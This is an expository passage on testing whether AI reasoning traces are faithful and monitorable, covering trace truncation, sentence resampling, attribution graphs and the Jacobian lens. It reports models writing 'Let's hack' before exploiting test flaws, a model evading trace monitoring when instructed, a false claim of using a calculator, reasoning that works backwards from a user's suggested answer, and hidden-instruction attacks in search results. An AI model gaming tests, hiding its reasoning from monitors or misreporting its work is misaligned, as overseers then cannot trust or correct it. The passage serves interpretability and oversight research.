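In the first test, the model had to answer using only the first sentence of each trace, then the first two, and so on. If it gave the same answer after one sentence as after the whole trace, it had probably settled on that answer before writing the rest. The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions.

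In the second test, the researchers' software inserted a mistake into the model's trace and let the model continue from there. One question states that 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four. The right answer is 0.3 × 24% = 7.2%. The software changed 24% to 20%. The model was clearly using the trace, because it went on to calculate 6%, which wasn't one of the choices, and picked 4.67%.

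*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) distinguishes what the two tests measure. Cutting the trace shows whether the model needs its reasoning, while inserting an error shows whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. The second test can be misleading with a capable model. If someone changed A's total from $460 to $480 in the supplier trace, the model might redo the sum and still recommend A. The answer would stay the same even though the model had read the trace closely enough to correct it.

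Lanham and colleagues found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, probably because they could answer more of the questions without it. But a reasoning trace can also affect an answer without improving it. On a set of logic questions, reasoning raised accuracy by only one percentage point, yet the traces affected the answers more than on any other task except algebra.

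Lanham and colleagues don't treat a pass as proof of faithfulness, because each test rules out only one way for a trace to be unfaithful. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes reasoning as faithful when the prompt affects the trace and the trace affects the answer, and as unfaithful when the prompt also affects the answer without going through the trace. An alteration test can show that the trace affects the answer, but it can't rule out this direct effect of the prompt.

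Other tests remove knowledge from the model instead of editing its text. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that the kinds of faithfulness these two approaches measure are related but asymmetric, so a good score on one doesn't guarantee a good score on the other.

### Replacing one sentence many times

Cutting a trace short can miss an important sentence that doesn't contain any part of the answer yet, such as a plan. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, get around this by letting the model finish its reasoning every time. For each sentence in a trace, they do the following:

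1. They have the model continue 100 times from just before the sentence, so that it writes some other sentence there and goes on to a final answer.
2. They discard continuations in which the new sentence means much the same as the original.
3. They have the model continue 100 times from just after the original sentence.
4. They compare the two sets of final answers.

Suppose the sentence is "I should add the shipping charges." With the sentence in place, 90% of continuations recommend A and 10% recommend B. With a different sentence there, 40% recommend A and 60% recommend B. Bogdan and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and larger for more different ones. Here it is

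0.4 × ln(0.4 / 0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6 / 0.1) ≈ 0.75.

One study tested 20 reasoning traces, averaging 144 sentences each, from a 14-billion-parameter model in the DeepSeek-R1 family. One problem asked how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model was initially on course to answer 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 becomes 0110 in binary and its leading zero doesn't count.

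The model's chance of reaching the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model started converting the number to decimal as an intermediate step. Forcing an immediate answer at that point doesn't reveal the sentence's importance, because the model hadn't calculated anything yet.

Across the 20 traces, sentences that made plans or expressed doubt affected the answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. This is probably because once a model has chosen a plan, it does much the same calculations in most continuations.

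### A dependency graph from experiments

The same continuations can show how sentences affect one another. The strength of an edge from sentence S to a later sentence F is

P(F appears | S kept) − P(F appears | S replaced),

where "appears" means that the continuation contains a sentence with a similar enough meaning. If "A's total is $460" appears in 95% of continuations with the sentence about shipping and 35% of those without it, the edge has a strength of 0.6. A negative number means that S makes F less likely. Bogdan and colleagues' web interface draws the sentences as nodes, makes the important ones larger and links those that affect each other with dashed lines.

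A graph inferred by reading can look the same as the resampled graph, but its edges mean something different. An edge in the resampled graph shows that writing one sentence made the model more likely to write another. ReasonDiag's edges, for example, show which earlier statements a claim relies on, according to GPT-5.

The logical links between steps can differ from the steps' measured influence on each other. "A's total is $460" relies on the $60 shipping charge, but if the charge is also in the note, the model may write the same total whether or not it has restated the charge, so the measured edge between those steps would be weak. Conversely, "Wait, let me check that" isn't a premise for anything, yet it may be the reason the model found an error.

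Bogdan and colleagues include instructions telling GPT-4o to infer the dependencies between sentences by reading them. One instruction is "Make sure there is a path from earlier sentences to the final answer." A graph that follows this instruction will connect the reasoning to the answer even if the reasoning had no effect on it.

The measured edges are uncertain too. They include indirect effects, where S leads to F through a third sentence. Bogdan and colleagues therefore tried a more direct method, which prevents the model from using a chosen sentence while it processes the later ones. The two methods' results had an average correlation of 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences less than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial given the measurement noise, but drawings based on the two methods could still differ a lot.

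Resampling also can't detect an influence that is present in every continuation. If the model leans towards A because the instruction names it first, it will still lean that way when a particular sentence is removed from the reasoning. The method shows which written sentences affected the answer, but an influence that the reasoning doesn't mention may have affected it more.

### Can a reader tell which steps mattered?

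In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compare the measured importance of reasoning steps with what the text suggests. They measure a step's importance by how much it changes the model's chance of reaching its final answer. Unlike the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this measure shows whether the step raised or lowered that chance, and it ignores shifts between other answers. They also point out that Bogdan and colleagues' filter leaves few continuations to compare when the model nearly always writes the same sentence.

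One reasoning trace on a geometry problem contains two similar-looking expressions of doubt. The first is about whether the model set up the problem incorrectly, and it doesn't change the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The second is about whether the model put point A in the wrong place. That step uncovers a sign error and raises the chance from about 52% to about 94%. ReTrace would probably give both steps the same label.

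Du and colleagues then asked language models to find the important steps from the text alone. This was hard because only about 2% of the steps were important. Noise in the measurements limited the achievable score, and the best model without special training reached about one-ninth of that limit. Models trained for the task reached roughly half of the limit on traces with wrong answers, but only 10–20% of it on traces with right answers.

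These results come mainly from mathematical problems and a very small model, and Du and colleagues didn't test human readers. But many displays already use a language model to decide which steps to highlight, and that model may well highlight the wrong ones.

Du and colleagues also combined their measure with the hint test. They found at least one important step in 58% of traces without a hint but in only 15% of traces with one, even though the model still wrote out its reasoning. The hint had often determined the answer before the reasoning started. If no step in a trace affects the answer, an inspector has good reason to look for a cause outside the trace.

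| Test | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | The trace omits a known influence | Influences that nobody planted |
| Shortened or altered trace | The answer depends on the trace | A shortcut that bypasses the trace |
| Resampled sentence | Which sentences changed the outcome | Influences present in every continuation |

### Why an incomplete trace can still be useful

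Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, accept that traces are incomplete but argue they are still useful for catching misbehaviour. A monitor doesn't need a full account of the reasoning if the trace contains an incriminating sentence. For example, models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their tests.

The main argument that some reasoning must pass through the trace on hard enough tasks comes from the design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading language models use. A Transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and information can move only from earlier layers to later ones. If each step of the reasoning needs the result of the one before, a long enough chain runs out of layers, and the model has to write an intermediate result as text and read it back in.

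Models also tend to reason in text when they don't have to, though Korbak and colleagues consider this tendency less dependable. Even on hard tasks, the trace might contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and some harmful actions may need hardly any reasoning. An incriminating trace is therefore much stronger evidence of a problem than a clean trace is of safety.

Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) offered some support for the argument. They pointed out that earlier failures of monitoring involved questions the model could answer without a reasoning trace. In their own experiments, where the model needed one, monitoring worked almost perfectly. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) likewise treats hard tasks as those where models have to reveal their reasoning.

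### A trace that was necessary but incomplete

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found exceptions. In one task, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions using facts about a patient. They looked at cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without a reasoning trace.

To see whether a fact such as the patient's sex mattered, they removed it from the case and compared the results over at least 1,000 traces of each kind. If p₁ is the share of correct diagnoses with the fact and p₀ the share without it, then at least

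R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

of the correct diagnoses depended on the fact. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, R is 0.2. At least a fifth of the correct traces should then mention the fact's influence. If only 2% do, the monitorability score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1, where 1 is the maximum.

The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never acknowledged either influence, so a doctor reading them would rarely learn that the patient's sex had affected the diagnosis.

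The patient's sex and the thyroxine entry seem to have influenced the answer mostly through the reasoning, even though the text didn't mention their influence. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model had instead taken such facts into account only at the end. They kept the reasoning from a version without the fact and added the fact just before the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry.

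These findings don't contradict Korbak and colleagues, who never claimed that a necessary trace would be complete. Bürger and colleagues suggest that a trace will reliably reveal something only if the model has to spend many consecutive steps on it. Planning to sabotage a project without getting caught may take that many steps, but slightly favouring one diagnosis doesn't. They have not tested this, and their experiments used harmless tasks and models of at most 31 billion parameters. Their score also doesn't penalise false claims of influence, so a model could get full marks by claiming that every fact mattered.

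### Measuring whether traces are useful for monitoring

Bürger and colleagues report that Guan, Wang and colleagues use "monitorability" to mean how well a monitor can tell whether an agent's behaviour has some chosen feature. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes three kinds of public tests from Guan, Wang and colleagues. In the first, the model's input is changed and the monitor tries to infer what changed in the model's reasoning. In the second, the problem has a known set of solutions and the monitor tries to identify which one the model followed. In the third, the monitor tries to identify a property of the output, such as whether the model cheated.

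The usual score, which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) also uses, multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags every case scores 1 × 0 = 0.

Developers have begun to publish such results. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash on tests of the solution process. DiffusionGemma scored about the same as Gemma, a more conventional model. These comparisons can reveal a decline from one model to another, but they don't establish what score would be good enough to rely on.

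*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes a check that takes less work, in which a language model rates how readable a trace is and how much of the reasoning it covers. The ratings may help track changes, but a model given only the text can easily miss what the text leaves out, so it might rate the thyroid traces highly.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) sets out five conditions that monitoring depends on and asks developers to publish an indicator for each.

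Korbak and colleagues warned that monitorability could be lost if developers reward traces for looking good, or build models that do more of their reasoning internally. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds badly specified rewards as another cause. Displays could also reduce monitorability. Korbak and colleagues note that showing users the traces would let them report problems, but might also pressure developers to train the traces to look safe. They make no recommendation either way.

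OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) for GPT-6 Astra states that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its trace and is less likely to include incriminating information. These findings come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to check models beyond reading their traces.

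Fortune (2026) reported a related concern about Astra's design, which reportedly passes information through the same layers repeatedly. This could let the model reason more between one written token and the next, which would weaken the argument that hard tasks force a model to reason in text. The experts Fortune cites were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further.

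### What a drawing of the trace adds

Suppose two models write the same thyroid diagnosis, word for word, but the patient's sex influenced only one model's answer. Software that draws a tree or graph from the text will produce the same picture for both, so the picture can't help an inspector work out which trace is faithful, however clear it is. It may still help her notice a contradiction or a missing premise in the text.

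A tidy layout can make a trace more convincing, as ReTrace's blocks may have done, but it gives an inspector no more evidence than the plain text that the trace matches what produced the answer. If the blocks come from a provider's summary, they may give less evidence than the plain text would.

A display can provide evidence of faithfulness if it includes experimental results, as Bogdan and colleagues' graph does. However, such experiments require a lot of computation. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average trace in their study needs about 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if each continuation is half as long as the trace.

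For a long agent run, a designer could test only the few links that matter most to the decision, such as the one between the shipping note and the recommendation of A. The display should then mark those links as tested, so that readers don't mistake the others for measured effects.

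## Can the model's internal computation be drawn instead?

Researchers who plant hints or resample sentences learn which pieces of text affect a model's answer, but not what the model does with that text. An attribution graph is an attempt to draw that computation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains how to build one, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from October 2024. Much the same group at Anthropic wrote both papers.

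### Building a copy out of features

Most language models alternate between attention layers, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and layers of artificial neurons, which process the information at each token. A designer could draw the neurons as nodes, but they would be hard to label usefully because a single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. Neurons probably respond this way because models represent more concepts than they have neurons and have to spread each concept over several of them.

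Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network to imitate the neuron layers using features (isolated patterns of internal activity). Training penalises this network for reproducing the layers' output inaccurately and for activating many features at once. The version for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. To label a feature, a person reads passages that strongly activate it and looks for what they have in common.

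Replacing the original model's neuron layers with these features produces the "replacement model", a rough copy of the original. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so it left out the easiest text.

To study a single prompt, the researchers add back whatever the copy's features failed to reproduce. They also take the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, directly from the original model. With these corrections, the copy gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the copy reaches the output in the same way.

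### Nodes, edges and errors

The graph has four kinds of node: prompt tokens, active features, possible next tokens and error nodes. Each feature node is tied to one position in the text, so the same feature can appear several times. An error node represents what the features failed to reproduce at one point. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method can't trace where the missing part came from.

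The edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is how active the source is on this prompt and w(s→t) is the strength of the direct connection between the two. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold.

For example, a feature that makes the model more likely to write "Austin" might receive these inputs (the numbers are invented):

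| Source | Activity | Connection | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "Say a capital" feature | 3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| "Other Texan cities" feature | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Error node | | | 0.7 |

The total is 4.0. Without the direct edge from "Texas" it would be 2.0. The graph can't explain the 0.7 from the error node.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the nodes that matter least to the output. It first rescales the edges into each node so that their sizes, ignoring minus signs, add up to 1. The edge from "Texas" has size 2.0 out of a total of 5.0, so it becomes 0.4. If "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", its influence along this path is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, and the software adds up its influence along all such paths. Pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses about a fifth of the behaviour that the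 full graph explained. For one prompt about an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes and a setting that pruned less left 236.

That is still a lot to read, so the researchers combine related features by hand. In the acronym example, three features responded to the word "Digital" in different ways, but only its first letter mattered, so the researchers put them in one box. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping but found no method that covered all the groups they needed. The simple diagrams in both papers therefore partly reflect the researchers' interpretation, much as the groups in ReTrace reflect Gemini's.

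### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It writes nothing in between, so the transcript can't show whether it worked out the state first or associated Dallas directly with Austin.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group that Lindsey and colleagues label "say a capital". Both paths lead to "say Austin". Direct edges also run from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use both this shortcut and the two-step route.

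These paths belong to the replacement model, and the researchers had to test them in the original. They fixed their labels and groups first, then suppressed one group at a time:

- Suppressing "Dallas" weakened the Texas features but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals.
- Suppressing "say a capital" left the Texas features largely unchanged, and Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

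They also made a graph for the same question about Oakland, and it contained California features instead of Texas ones. When they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The prompt still mentioned only Dallas, so this is strong evidence that the model's answer depends on an internal step that represents the state.

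However, the tests are coarser than the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually change a whole group of features at once and report the range of layers where the change has the greatest effect. The technique also guarantees some of the agreement between features, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in what the model writes.

### How Haiku adds, and how it says it adds

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school, but the graph for that answer shows a different method.

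| | Haiku's account | The graph |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so write 5 | A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9" promotes answers ending in 5 |
| Tens | Carry the 1; 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 | Features for the rough size of the two numbers put the sum near 92 |
| Result | 95 | The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95 |

In both accounts, the 6 and the 9 produce the 5, but the graph contains no carried 1. The model estimates the size of the sum while it works out the last digit, and combines the two at the end.

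Interventions largely support the graph. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36 in 36 + 59, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The answer stayed about the right size, and only the last digit changed. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The 8 matches the last digit of 9 + 9, but suppressing the final 9 of 59 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would predict.

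The feature for 6 and 9 is also active outside arithmetic problems. It was active, for instance, when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's numbering makes the year 1959 + 36 = 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 and 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the two accounts differ because the model learned them separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its method of adding is whatever training happened to produce. An inspector who reads the explanation would learn how people add, but could not tell from it that Haiku had used a different method.

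Haiku gave this explanation after its answer, which makes it a weaker test than a reasoning trace. If Haiku had written "carry the 1" before answering, it could have read those words and used them.

### Tracing the written reasoning

Lindsey and colleagues also looked at three cases in which the model wrote out its working before answering. In one, it needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64 to find this, as its text implied. When the user suggested other answers, the model sometimes second-guessed itself but always gave the right answer in the end.

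The other two cases required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator and gave a number. The graph contains no sign of a calculation, although Lindsey and colleagues can't rule out that their method missed one. An inspector could have caught the false claim without a graph, because the transcript contains no call to a calculator.

In the last case, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and to have got 4. Haiku had to find a cosine and multiply it by 5. According to the graph, it divided the suggested 4 by 5 and wrote 0.8 as the cosine. Suppressing the features for "4" or for dividing by 5 made 0.8 less likely, and when the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working changed to match.

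A hint test could also have shown that the suggestion determined the answer, but the graph shows how: the model worked backwards from the suggestion. The graph doesn't show why the model used the suggestion at all, which depends on attention. The researchers also chose these prompts with a good idea of what they would find, an advantage that someone auditing an unfamiliar run would not have.

### What the graphs leave out

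Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are all from that quarter, so browsing them gives too favourable an impression of the method. They say that even in those cases the graph captures only a small fraction of what the model does.

Attention causes many of the failures, because the method copies the attention patterns from the original model without explaining them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but it leaves out how the model identified 1945 as the right answer, which is what a reader would most want to know. Ameisen and colleagues call the graphs "essentially useless" in many cases of this kind.

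Sometimes most of the nodes are error nodes. When a user asked for malicious software using scrambled spelling, Haiku refused. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node.

A graph also shows only active features, though an inactive one may be what matters. In Haiku, features for being unable to answer a question are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. If a name is familiar but the model lacks the information to answer, this suppression can lead it to make up an answer. The graph would not show the suppressed features unless someone suspected they mattered and added them.

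The labels may also be wrong. In arithmetic, researchers can test a feature on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when it is active. One feature is for adding 6 and 9, but before running this test, the researchers thought it represented any sum ending in 5. Ameisen and colleagues expect such mistakes to be much more common for features involved in, for example, refusing a request, which nobody can test as thoroughly.

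### How well do the graphs predict the model?

Ameisen and colleagues switched off individual features in the original model and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graph had estimated. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 (1 would mean the graph had ordered the effects perfectly), so strong links in a graph usually reflect real effects in the model.

They also made the same internal changes in the original model and in the corrected copy. One layer later, the effects were reasonably similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). The differences grew substantially over later layers, so a long path is less reliable than a single edge. The largest sets of features reproduced the original's activity best but predicted the effects of changes slightly less well.

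A neat graph can also omit real steps. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with an older kind of feature, which affects only one layer, contains a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The newer kind can affect many layers, which reduces the path to features in the first layer. This makes the graph much easier to read, but if features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other from layer to layer in the original model, the shorter graph leaves that out.

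These are the developers' own tests, and outsiders can't repeat them on Haiku because Anthropic doesn't publish the model, but they can use the method on other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a library that builds attribution graphs for popular models with public weights. It also lets users set features to any value and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia, which hosts the interactive display, reports replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind. These results support the claim that the method works on other models, but they aren't fully independent because Anthropic took part.

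### Words that never reach the transcript

A newer method reads out words that a model is ready to use but may never write, rather than drawing a graph. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, working mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

At each layer, a model's state at a token is a long list of numbers, h. The researchers measured how a small change in h affects the model's final layer, at that token and at later ones, and averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. This gives a table of numbers, J, for each layer. The words come from

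word scores = softmax(W × norm(J × h)),

where norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning its final state into scores for tokens, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging is there to find words that the state would tend to bring up in many contexts, and not only the word that the model is about to write. Gurnee and colleagues call the method the Jacobian lens, and the part of the model's activity that it picks out the J-space.

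One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the expected answer 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. These swaps had to happen earlier in the model than swaps of the answers themselves, so "spider" was not just another representation of the number 8.

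A model can work through several steps without writing them out. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens on Opus 4.5 showed 21, then 42 and then 49 at successively later layers, but only 49 appeared in the output. The steps can also be unrelated to the text the model is writing. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about an old painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in the lens partway through the word "crookedly", but the output contained only the sentence about the painting.

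Written reasoning seems to take over part of this work. Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the ten strongest lens words at each token, except any that the model was about to write. On school mathematics problems, this did much less damage when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The result fits Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model needs text to hold intermediate results once a task is hard enough. The spider question and the sum above are evidently not that hard.

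It would be a mistake to treat the lens words as the model's real reasoning, because a word in the lens may have no effect on what the model is doing. In one experiment, the model read passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. Replacing it with "French" changed the model's answer when the researchers asked what the language was. It also changed the famous author that the model named, from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when the model had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish after the replacement.

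In the other experiment, the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width and broke its lines in about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length somehow. But no numbers appeared in the lens until the researchers asked for the length directly.

The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity, and Anthropic notes that the model can write fluently, recall simple facts and use correct grammar without it. The lens also detects only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, a first step in checking the method outside Anthropic.

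### From one token to a whole run

An attribution graph explains one output token on one prompt. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture after one to two hours, not counting time spent on tests. Anthropic estimates a few hours for a prompt of only tens of words, and says that analyzing reasoning thousands of words long would require improving both the method and how people interpret its results.

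The supplier run has six model calls. If each produced 50 tokens, a complete account would need 300 graphs, one for each token. That would take 7 to 15 weeks of full-time work to explain a recommendation that saves the buyer $15. The graphs would also be separate. The graph for "60" in the sub-agent's note ends at that token, and the main agent's graphs start from the same token in its input. They are connected only by the note, which the transcript already contains.

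An inspector could instead graph a single token, but the final answer is often a poor choice. If the reasoning trace already contains "so A is cheaper", the graph for the final "A" may show little more than copying. The inspector could first use resampling to find the sentence where the model made the decision. Even there, choosing between two named suppliers is much like answering a multiple-choice question, and graphs of such answers tend to leave out the reason for the choice.

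The Jacobian lens is easier to apply to long texts because nobody has to group features by hand. Gurnee and colleagues have used it to look for problems that matter in agent runs. When Sonnet 4.5 read search results containing hidden instructions, the lens showed words related to this kind of attack. In some safety tests, it showed "fake" and "fictional", and when the researchers suppressed those words, the model sometimes misbehaved in ways it had not before. In a model trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick".

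The lens's output is far longer than the transcript, though. Listing the top ten words at each of 25 layers produces 250,000 words for a 1,000-token passage. For a long run, another language model would have to read the output, and its labels would need the same checks as any judge's.

Lindsey and colleagues write that finding no problem in their graphs would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, since the method could easily have missed one. Both methods also require access to the model's internals. A buyer of a commercial agent has only its text and would have to rely on the provider to examine the model's computation.
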